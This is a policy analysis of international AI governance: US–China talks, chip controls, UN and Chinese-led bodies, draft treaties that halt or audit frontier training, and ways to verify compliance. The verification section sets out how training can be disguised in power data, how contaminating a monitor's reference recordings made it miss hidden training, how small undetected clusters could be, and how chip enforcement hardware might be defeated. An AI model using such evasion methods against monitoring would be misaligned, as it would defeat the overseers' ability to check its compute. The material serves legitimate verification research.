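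After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. When President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so in their official accounts, so the evidence for the new, much broader commitment is weaker.

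Supporters of small steps can point to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, though they had been negotiating about tests for years and had just survived the Cuban missile crisis. Semafor found American opinion divided, but not along party lines, on even talking to China about AI, with some people seeing value in a dialogue and others thinking it could backfire. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

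### Chips as bargaining power

The United States could offer China more advanced chips in exchange for limits on AI development or inspections. So far it has kept export controls out of the AI talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The most advanced American AI chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the export rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

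It is unclear how much China would concede for access. AsiaOne quoted Bessent as saying there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips, although he thought those were probably many years behind. Access to rented computing power may matter more. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

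A supplier can deliver chips in stages and stop if the buyer breaks the agreement, which gives them an advantage over the secrets that the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to exchange in 1946. The buyer keeps the chips it has, but they age, and it loses access to the next generation. However, the chips would make China a stronger competitor, so the United States would have to trust the inspections before it sold many.

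American officials have defended the controls mainly as a way to preserve the US lead. If that is their purpose, relaxing them would defeat it. The controls give the United States bargaining power only if its government is willing to relax them in return for concessions, and it has not publicly said what concessions would be enough.

China has a similar tool in rare earths, metals needed to make many electronic and military products. It restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 Washington was still trying to restore supplies, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, so negotiators could in principle combine chips, rare earths and AI safety in one deal, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the safety talks.

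### The UN and the states left out

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules.

The United States opposed the panel anyway. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay voted with the United States. The panel has no binding powers, but American officials seem to fear a precedent, as they did in 1990 when they resisted the ozone fund. A government that can be outvoted by that margin has good reason to keep binding powers away from the Assembly. At the first Global Dialogue in July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle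 breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The UN press release quoted in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Sputnik gives 42. The draft supports the panel and the dialogue, calls for developing countries to have more access to AI, and says AI should not be the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December, but it would not be binding even if it passed.

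The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. Mills calls the vote the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded, but it is a poor measure of support for the UN's role, because some governments were probably opposing Russia as much as the text. No EU member had voted against the panel's appointment in February, and the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* lists the draft's co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

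The resentment behind such votes predates the Russian draft. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of them. Seven states had taken part in all of them, and the other 68 in some.

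The figure of seven is partly a product of the method, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, which has only seven members. The figure of 118 is harder to dismiss. Those states missed little by not signing voluntary principles, but they could lose much more if the same small group wrote binding rules on who may buy chips or train large models. Besides the panel and the dialogue, the advisory body recommended a global AI fund and a network to train people in developing countries. A body that oversees advanced AI could start without most of the 118, since they host no leading developers, but it would need more of them later to stop developers from moving to countries it doesn't oversee.

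### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also begun to build its own institution. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine states signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. By TNW's count, the founders are China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve other Asian states. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

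The official announcement, in China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes an independent body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe, and equitable". Its guiding principle is "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy. The announcement does not give the voting rules or mention inspectors or penalties. "Extensive consultation" might mean that members decide by consensus, but the phrase does not specify who decides when they disagree. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China took enough votes to block the most important decisions. If it has done the same in the new organization, the other members will have little power over China, the only founder with leading AI developers.

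Analysts quoted by TNW see the organisation mainly as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements. It could give them training and cheap models, which many of them want more than inspections. China gains partners and loses little, as long as the organisation has no power over Chinese companies. The organisation puts little pressure on the United States, which does not need what it offers, to join.

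### Britain, the G20 and human control

In September 2026, 22 states led by Finland and Norway declared that people must stay in charge of AI. They wanted to require developers to test frontier systems before release, and they raised the possibility of a new body similar to the IAEA. The United States, China and Britain did not sign, according to Mills.

Two months later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made human control the main principle of his own plan. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

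1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any government could accept the first and last of these as general aims. Xi has endorsed human control, and Bessent says Trump has done so for military decisions. The second and third would be harder to accept, since developers would have to disclose information and let outsiders check their work. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This help is useful to governments that cannot test models themselves, but much less useful to the United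 States and China.

The G20 is also a difficult place to make binding rules. It works by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia can each block a text, and its declarations create no legal duties. A G20 statement in September 2026, during the US presidency of the group, stressed national sovereignty, which is hard to reconcile with outside inspection. The compact might still lead to something stronger. The 1985 ozone convention limited no chemicals, and governments agreed on the first limits two years later. By then, however, scientists had discovered the ozone hole, and the United States was pressing for controls.

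### The first binding AI treaty

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped negotiate it although they are not members of the Council. Negotiators made three important concessions to keep the support of these four countries and some European governments.

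| Subject | What the convention allows |
|---|---|
| National security | States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though other international law still applies. National defence is outside the convention altogether. |
| Research | It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. |
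| Private companies | States must address the risks from private companies, but may choose between applying the convention's rules to them and taking "other appropriate measures". |

The last of these was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted the convention to cover only public bodies. The security exemption also suited European governments, whose own AI law contains a similar one.

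These exemptions cover most of what an oversight body for advanced AI would need to see. Training a new model, or using AI to develop its successor, is exempt because it is research on a system that is not yet available for use. Military projects are also exempt. Members report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

The concessions did secure the Biden administration's signature in September 2024, on the first day the convention was open for signing, alongside those of Britain, the European Union and others. But the United States has not ratified the convention, and China has not signed it. The treaty can take effect without either country because it needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

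The convention allows almost no reservations (exemptions that a state claims for itself when it joins), so the negotiators had to write the concessions into the text for everyone. European states that ratify it therefore get rules that negotiators weakened partly for the United States, which may never join. An exemption for the United States alone would have had no effect if it stayed out, but other governments might not have accepted the unequal treatment.

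## What oversight bodies for AI have been proposed, and who would control them?

Researchers have drafted treaties that would halt development of the most capable AI, treaties that would let it continue under inspection, and a plan to transfer it to a single joint project. Depending on the proposal, control would rest with the United States and China, with the United States and its allies, or with national testing institutes. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but several are detailed enough to show which parties could outvote others.

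### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all mental tasks, because they think nobody knows how to control such a system and it could cause human extinction. The halt would last until researchers had learned how to control ASI, which might take decades.

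An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could appoint a director, set a budget or approve an inspection only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update definitions, and either country could veto its decisions. The director could tighten some rules at once, for example by lowering a compute threshold, if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it in the Council.

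The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. A French laboratory training a model in this range would therefore need American and Chinese permission, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work, as it might for medicine or self-driving cars.

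Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose the sixteen-chip limit based on what a hidden cluster could do. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

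A member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and relying on their intelligence agencies to check on each other.

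It also lets any member act alone if there is credible evidence that someone is building ASI. These "Protective Actions" range from cyber sabotage to air strikes. Except in an emergency, the member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Council would review each action afterwards, but the member would not need its permission, so a veto could not stop the action. Henry Wallace had made the same point about vetoes under the atomic plan of 1946.

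### How would it start?

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once, so they sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against targets such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. The full agreement would take effect only after they had negotiated limits and tested ways of checking them.

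The warning channel that Trump and Xi accepted in September 2026 resembles part of the second step, though the two governments have not agreed to give notice of training runs. A common objection to the later steps is that they lack political will. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support might change governments' minds. That is possible, but the plan would then depend on an event whose timing no one controls.

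Delay would also weaken the draft, because its limits apply mainly to training and people could go on using models that already exist. Scher and colleagues wrote that governments would also have to control the use of models if developers had already trained one that could do much of the work of AI research. If the systems developers now use to build their successors are already that capable, an agreement signed now would need more intrusive rules than the draft's.

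### Where should the threshold be?

Almost every proposal uses a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, to decide which models to regulate. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total for a training run is fairly easy to estimate in advance. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the proposals use computation as a rough substitute, although two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in ability.

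The chosen compute thresholds differ by orders of magnitude. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared treaty proposals with existing and attempted laws and found that the proposals generally set lower thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. The proposed treaties would regulate models starting at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. Some added a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory could train a model, and a few set another above which nobody could.

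OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the level at which the ban in the MIRI draft would start. According to MIRI, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

A fixed threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year:

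computation needed after t years = computation needed now ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years, and a developer could then train it without crossing the MIRI draft's limit. The technical body could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where former AI researchers worked. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a long halt last.

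Their argument is sound if the halt has to last for decades. A treaty meant to buy a few years could set its threshold low and leave research unrestricted. A treaty that only requires tests could use a much higher threshold, which would affect a handful of large companies instead of universities and would probably meet less resistance.

### What would other countries get?

Countries that joined the MIRI agreement could own advanced AI chips under supervision and buy more. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and could also stop them from renting chips remotely. Non-members that tried to build ASI would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

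Scher and colleagues justify such force as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That is a stretch, since the article covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members would promise not to retaliate against one another for these actions, but a country outside the agreement could treat a raid on its data centre as the start of a war.

The most obvious complaint about a council of only the United States and China is that it lacks legitimacy. Other members could recommend amendments at a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore them. India or France would be accepting rules that the two rivals could agree to rewrite at any time, even if every other member objected. Many governments already resent the veto that five countries hold on the UN Security Council, and this arrangement would give them less of a say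 than the UN does.

Supporters of a small council reply that it can act quickly and that no agreement will work without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues leave room to add members with significant power over AI, and they think a coalition led by the two countries could attract nearly everyone else. They are probably right that others would join, since few countries could manage without access to chips. But a government that joins under that pressure has little reason to report a smuggler or search hard for hidden clusters on its own territory.

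*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by MIRI's leaders, tries to solve this problem. It contains much the same halt but a very different council, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected from different regions. Each would have one vote, and a simple majority could approve an inspection. All the member states would also meet at least once a year to set policy. Poorer countries would have far more influence under this version, but the United States and China would be less likely to join because an inspection could be approved even if both voted against it.

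Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast AI development should go. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both states and AI companies. It might have more moral authority than two governments, but it would need governments to carry out its decisions. It could perhaps advise a council that had the power to act.

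### Would the two powers want restraint?

A council of any size would achieve little if its most powerful members preferred to race each other to develop AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

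Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They note that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why both countries are investing so much in it. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, published a design that falls between these positions. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare them with lists of chips. The two sides would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach. But the article warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

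Much of this disagreement depends on whether the winner of a race to build advanced AI could control it. MIRI believes the winner probably could not, in which case winning is worth little and each country should be glad to stop as long as the other does. If the winner could keep control, it might gain lasting military superiority, and a leading country would want a great deal in return for giving up that chance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. Evidence about whether developers can control more capable systems might therefore help bring about an agreement more than any change to the voting rules would.

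### Audits instead of a halt

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let developers continue as long as their models passed inspection. It would apply to civilian and military models, and its supporters accept that it would need both the United States and China. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would set and revise a compute threshold and test each model above it during and after development. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could check a company's security and management.

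Testing may not be good enough for this job. The British institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe, and no test can cover every way a model might cause harm. After an inconclusive test, the developer could carry on if the institutes had to prove danger, but would have to stop if it had to prove safety itself. The treaty is closer to the second rule, since the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but with today's tests a strict institute might never be convinced.

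National institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. An American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese one Chinese models, and each government would have to trust the other's examiners. China also has no single official institute, although researchers have identified five organisations that together do similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. This would help, but each government would still be responsible for stopping its own companies.

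*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stronger inducement. Its International AI Agency would develop common standards, monitor whether companies and data centres met them, and help other countries benefit from AI. The agency would also promote frontier development, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear power. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.

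Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is software and therefore hard to control. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes huge data centres and scarce chips. He also points out that many steps in making those chips are each done by only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. His plan relies on this remaining true, and he accepts that it would be much less attractive if developers no longer needed so much computing power.

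Access to chips would give a country such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia a strong reason to join. It would do less to restrain the United States, which designs most of the chips, or China, which is trying to make its own. A chip agreement could therefore leave the two leaders free to race each other, as the nuclear bargain did. One advantage of Belfield's plan is that it can start small, with voluntary tests by national institutes, followed by shared standards and only later by inspections. But the plan assumed that governments and companies would cooperate more over time, and the reported refusals to share new models with the British institute cast doubt on that.

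### Starting with a convention

A framework convention sets out general aims and a way of making decisions, and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The ozone rules began this way.

One such plan for AI, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would restrict development according to risk. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a joint international laboratory would develop any model that exceeded a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop a model whose risk was "unacceptable" until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. Defining the levels by risk avoids a numerical threshold that would soon go out of date, but it also gives governments more to argue about, because two experts may assign the same model to different levels.

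A convention may also change nothing, because governments can sign it, take credit and never agree on the protocols. The climate convention of 1992 gained nearly universal membership, but the United States refused to ratify the first protocol with binding limits, and global emissions kept rising. Supporters can answer that a convention at least creates regular meetings and a place to agree on limits quickly after a scare. This happened with ozone, but the United States already wanted controls. If neither Washington nor Beijing wants limits on AI, a convention won't persuade them. It could do harm if leaders used it as a reason to postpone something stronger.

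Some researchers doubt that any new treaty is feasible soon. Scholefield and colleagues report that these researchers advise strengthening the existing mix of UN bodies, summits, technical standards and national institutes, with different states joining different parts. Governments would give up little under this approach, but nothing in that mix could make a company stop training a model.

### A joint project led by the United States

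The research organisation Forethought has outlined an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project is meant to eventually build superintelligence safely, rather than prevent it. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included mainly because advanced chips depend on their companies.

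The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and votes would follow ownership, so it could make ordinary decisions alone and block any decision it opposed. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders. The other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67 percent, just enough to make any decision without the rest of the world.

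Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission. Countries outside it that accepted the same limit would get access to some of its models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders could shut them down. The plan would split the encrypted models among the founders so that no one country could take them. Forethought doubts that the US government would accept the shutdown switches and is tentative about the whole idea.

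China could buy a stake, but even if it bought all 23 percent on offer to later members, it would have less than half the American share. To the Chinese government, the project would look like an attempt by the United States and its allies to win the AI race with pooled money. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. China might respond by speeding up its own work, stealing the project's models or threatening its data centres.

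Forethought answers that a large lead would allow the project to slow down at the most dangerous moments, and that China would do better under this plan than if the United States built AGI alone. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a joint project to an American one, but it gives China little reason to trust either. The United States could use its majority to continue at full speed, and China would have only a promise that the project would not use its technology against China. Belfield proposes a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage. By then they might have spent years preparing to compete.

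### Would a monopoly be easier to agree on?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no case in which a major power had clearly restricted a powerful military technology that lacked a substitute. Several well-known treaties fit this pattern. The naval powers scrapped battleships in the 1920s but kept building cruisers and submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range missiles on land in the 1980s but retained similar ones on ships and aircraft. Both could renounce germ weapons in 1972 because they had nuclear ones. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable substitute.

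The finding is a serious warning, but it depends on what counts as a substitute. Almost any weapon can replace another to some extent, so it is hard to imagine a case that would clearly disprove the finding. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a possible exception, since nothing else could shoot missiles down, though the defences of the time may have been too ineffective to count as powerful. Advanced AI may also differ from earlier weapons in being dangerous to its owner, and a state has less need of a substitute for something it expects to lose control of.

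One option Emery-Xu and colleagues consider is an international monopoly, in which a single body does the most dangerous work and states give up doing it themselves. The historical pattern strengthens the case for this, because each member would keep a share in the technology. Inspection would also be simpler, as it would have been under the American atomic plan of 1946, because any large training run outside the monopoly would be a breach.

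The project Forethought proposes would come close to a monopoly if everyone else complied, but the United States would control it. China would probably accept a project only if both countries could veto what it built and who could use it. The two countries would also have to share their most valuable secrets before knowing whether the arrangement would last. If it broke down, the country that had contributed less might leave with more than it brought. If the project succeeded, whoever controlled the laboratory would have no competitor to restrain them.

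Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a system based on verification or a ban on the technology's spread would be most feasible. They recommend starting with steps that would help in all three cases. That seems right, since the choice depends largely on whether inspectors can tell permitted AI work from forbidden work. If they can, states could keep their own laboratories and would need a monopoly less.

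### The designs compared

| Design | Members | Seats and decisions | Main duties | Inducements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, then other states | Two Council seats, and both must agree | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²² | Access to chips, assurance about rivals | Sanctions, then sabotage or force by any member |
| If Anyone Builds It | All states | Fifteen Council seats, usually a simple majority | Much the same halt | Access to chips | Much the same measures |
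| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | All states, including the United States and China | National institutes set the threshold and judge models | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Trade, shared benefits | Each government stops its own developers |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | States with certified regulation | Standards grow out of institutes' work and summits | Common standards, monitoring | Advanced chips, shared benefits | Loss of chip imports |
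| Framework convention | Open to all states | Members negotiate each protocol | General aims first, limits by level of risk later | Low cost of joining | Depends on the protocol |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States and eight allies, with others buying in | United States has 52 percent, and major decisions need two-thirds | No training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission | Profits, chips, access to models | Exclusion from AI trade |

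## How could AI work be inspected without exposing secrets?

Inspectors could check many limits on AI without seeing a company's models or data, by counting chips, measuring electricity use and testing samples of the company's work on a sealed computer. Site visits, interviews and whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but the methods that would best protect secrets exist only as designs or small trials.

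States won't accept a limit on AI unless they can check that their rivals are keeping it. They also won't accept checks that expose military work, trade secrets or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so an inspection that leaked them could speed up the race that the limit was meant to slow. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, note that a neutral inspector who saw everything and reported only whether states were keeping the limit would solve this problem, if the major powers could find one they all trusted.

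The chemical weapons treaty allows "managed access", which lets a host country cover sensitive equipment during inspections. This would help less with AI, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing.

### Finding the chips

Belfield's plan for a chip agreement relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips, which would also help inspectors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that an agency could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A register would show how much computing power each country and company had, but not what they did with it. The technology is largely available, but the governments that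 host these companies would have to agree to the tracking.

Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million to an owner but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

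Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified buildings from images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The table estimates how long hidden sites of different sizes would need for a forbidden training run, using the chip speed assumed in the MIRI draft treaty.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
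|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |

Sceptics are right that a low limit would be very hard to police. A container of 100 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in four months, and satellites would probably never detect the container. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to check, but that advantage would shrink as training became more efficient. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold each year, in about two years 1,000 chips will be able to do what takes 10,000 today.

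A determined state could also disguise a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of checking do. Their main reassurance is that, if new chips are tracked successfully, inspectors need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began, and those will age.

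### Telling what the chips are doing

At a declared data centre, inspectors can count chips and check seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Between visits, inspectors can use chips' electricity use to tell broadly what kind of work they are doing. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Power use is less regular during inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used measurements of the current in one Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to their system.

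An operator might try to disguise training as something else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current supplied to one chip during permitted work, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. But it depended on the reference recording containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

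A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than one on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect training. The best method they found for disguising training escaped detection for a full day in 13 percent of runs, and in small-scale tests it multiplied the computation needed to train a model by between 1.9 and 3.7. The detector also flagged other computing work whose power use had a similar rhythm.

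Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The same team's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that these readings put only a weak limit on how much work an operator could hide, because the operator can change how much energy each operation uses. Very precise readings can reveal too much, since earlier researchers worked out details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A treaty might therefore have to specify how sensitive inspectors' instruments could be.

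Checking the data that enters and leaves a building would give stronger evidence. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that computes a "hash" of each message, a short code that acts as its fingerprint. Inspectors can't reconstruct the message from its hash, but if the company later changes the message, the hash will no longer match. The company keeps the messages, gives inspectors only the hashes, and can watch the cable carrying the hashes to make sure nothing else gets out. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers.

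### People and intelligence agencies

People can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a secret site or a plan to deceive inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking. Three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The others are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

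Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Small sites employ few people who could report one, and a government may punish anyone who talks. The defectors who exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme came forward only after it had run for more than a decade.

Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's consent, and the United States and China would do so whatever the terms of a treaty. But a government may withhold its evidence to protect its sources, as accusers have reason to do under the chemical weapons treaty, and other governments may not believe its accusation. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving a violation to a council of member states.

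### Chips that report or enforce

Petrie and colleagues propose building inspection into the hardware through what they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that could read everything going in and out of the chip. This processor could combine records from many chips and certify that a company had trained a model with, say, less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without giving the exact figure. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to sign such statements, and it could also disable the chip.

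A reporting-only version would certify what the chips had done and leave any response to governments, while an enforcing version would block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that several major states should have to sign any change to the rules with cryptographic keys. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months so that nobody could keep using old ones. If the group failed to agree on new rules, a majority of the signing states could extend the current ones, which would prevent one state from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

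Aarne and Petrie think a reporting-only agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips' hardware, even though it would be easier to leave. A state could abandon the reporting-only agreement at once, because nothing in its chips would stop it. To escape the enforced one, it would have to defeat the hardware or make chips without it. But if one side broke the reporting-only agreement, the other could respond immediately, so neither would gain much by going first. Under the enforced agreement, a state that had secretly learned to disable the hardware could get ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. It could also refuse to sign any change that would lift those restrictions.

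In a model of two rivals, even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race could keep both in an agreement. This assumes that each rival values winning 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that it would have a 75 percent chance of winning if it broke the agreement first.

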